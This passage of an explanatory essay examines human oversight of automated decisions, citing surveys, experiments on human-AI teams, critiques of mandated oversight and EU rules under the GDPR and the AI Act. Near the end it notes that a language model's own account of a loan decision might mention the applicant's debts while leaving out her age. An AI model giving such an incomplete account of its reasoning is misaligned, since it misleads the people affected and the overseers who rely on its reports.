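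Distrust of AI companies is a separate matter, because a person can distrust a company's motives and still think a well-tested program should read scans, or trust the company and still want a human judge. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, only 23% of Americans trusted AI companies to put safety over profits. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which distrust extended to technology executives.

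In the Rutgers survey, 46% expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but fewer than 10% would let it make any of the five decisions unsupervised. At least three-quarters of the confident respondents must therefore have wanted a human involved in each decision.

Leaders of AI companies have also argued about control, though mostly over much larger powers. Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported keeping humans in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours giving up human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI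 that completes a task, such as driving a car. Parole and loan decisions fall between the two, because they are single tasks that exercise power over people.

### Does a human improve the decision?

People who want a human to have the final say often assume that the human will catch the machine's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did much better than people alone. But on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

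People and AI working together tended to outperform either alone when people were better at the task, but adding a human tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text and images. The experiments used systems that are now old, and the losses may have become more common because AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

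In two later trials, doctors using GPT-4 did not clearly outperform the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that 50 doctors diagnosed written cases about equally well with and without GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone did clearly better than either group. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial on how to manage patients' care, the model helped doctors, who then performed about as well as the model alone.

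Even a capable overseer can do harm. Suppose an official reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions made by a program, corrects half of its mistakes, and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct decisions.

| | Program wrong in 20% of cases | Program wrong in 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without the official | 200 | 40 |
| Mistakes the official misses | 100 | 20 |
| Correct decisions the official spoils | 40 | 48 |
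| Mistakes with the official | 140 | 68 |

The same official prevents 60 mistakes in one scenario and adds 28 in the other. At these rates, reviewing the program's decisions helps only if the program is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. As a program becomes more accurate, an overseer has to be more selective about overriding it to be of any use.

Sele and Chugunova (2024) found a similar tension between acceptance and accuracy in *Putting a human in the loop*, a forecasting experiment with 292 people. Participants were somewhat more likely to choose an algorithm over another person when they could adjust its recommendation. But they were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations than the more accurate ones.

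Field evidence on human control of a moral decision is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. A technical fault had made the county's software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike participants in most experiments, they had experience of the work and access to information besides the score. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments may help when people know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

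### When required oversight gives false assurance

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a human to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they do not work. Research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overruling it when it is wrong.

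Green thinks these policies may be worse than useless. If a court can answer every complaint about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the judge who has the final say, it can keep using one it should have rejected. The judge then takes the blame for mistakes that began with the vendor who built the system and the officials who bought it.

Green would instead put the burden on the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. An agency might offer evidence like the Allegheny County study, though that study would apply only to similar staff doing similar work.

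Several legal scholars accept much of this criticism but see more value in human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that correcting errors is only one reason to include a person. A person may also justify the decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down or treat those affected with dignity. A prisoner may value a hearing in front of someone who listens, even if the hearing never changes the result. That benefit would not show up in an experiment that measures only accuracy.

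This reply works only if the institution is honest about the human's role. If a prisoner believes the board member is checking the program's calculation, when the member is there only to listen, the prisoner has the false assurance Green describes.

Johann Laux offers a different reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He argues that overseers can be incompetent or biased, so institutions should be designed to guard against their failures, as democracies guard against those of people in power. For example, overseers could decide in groups, serve limited terms and have to justify their decisions. Such checks might catch an official who approves everything without reading it, but they would also take time, and organisations often automate to save time.

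### What European law grants

European Union law gives people some rights to human control, but not all of them apply yet. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

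If the bank in the loan example were in the EU, it would probably have to show that automatic scoring was necessary before it could use the contract exception. The applicant could then ask a human to review the refusal. Article 22 does not entitle her to a different result or to have a human decide from the start.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a bank could have an employee approve every score with a click. European data protection authorities therefore expect the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee formally make the final decision.

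The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that providing a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the applicant to reduce her debts to £6,000.

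The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and courts. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These design requirements give overseers the power to veto but cannot guarantee that they will use it well.

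These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 14, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among those affected. The rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices will apply even later. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect in 2028.

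Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a human makes with AI's help. It is less clear whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the delay to Chapter III does not obviously cover it. But Chapter III contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so an organisation might argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

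Once Article 86 clearly applies, it will require "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The bank could meet this requirement fairly easily for its scoring rule. If it used a language model instead, it could not safely copy the model's own explanation, which might mention the applicant's debts and leave out her age.
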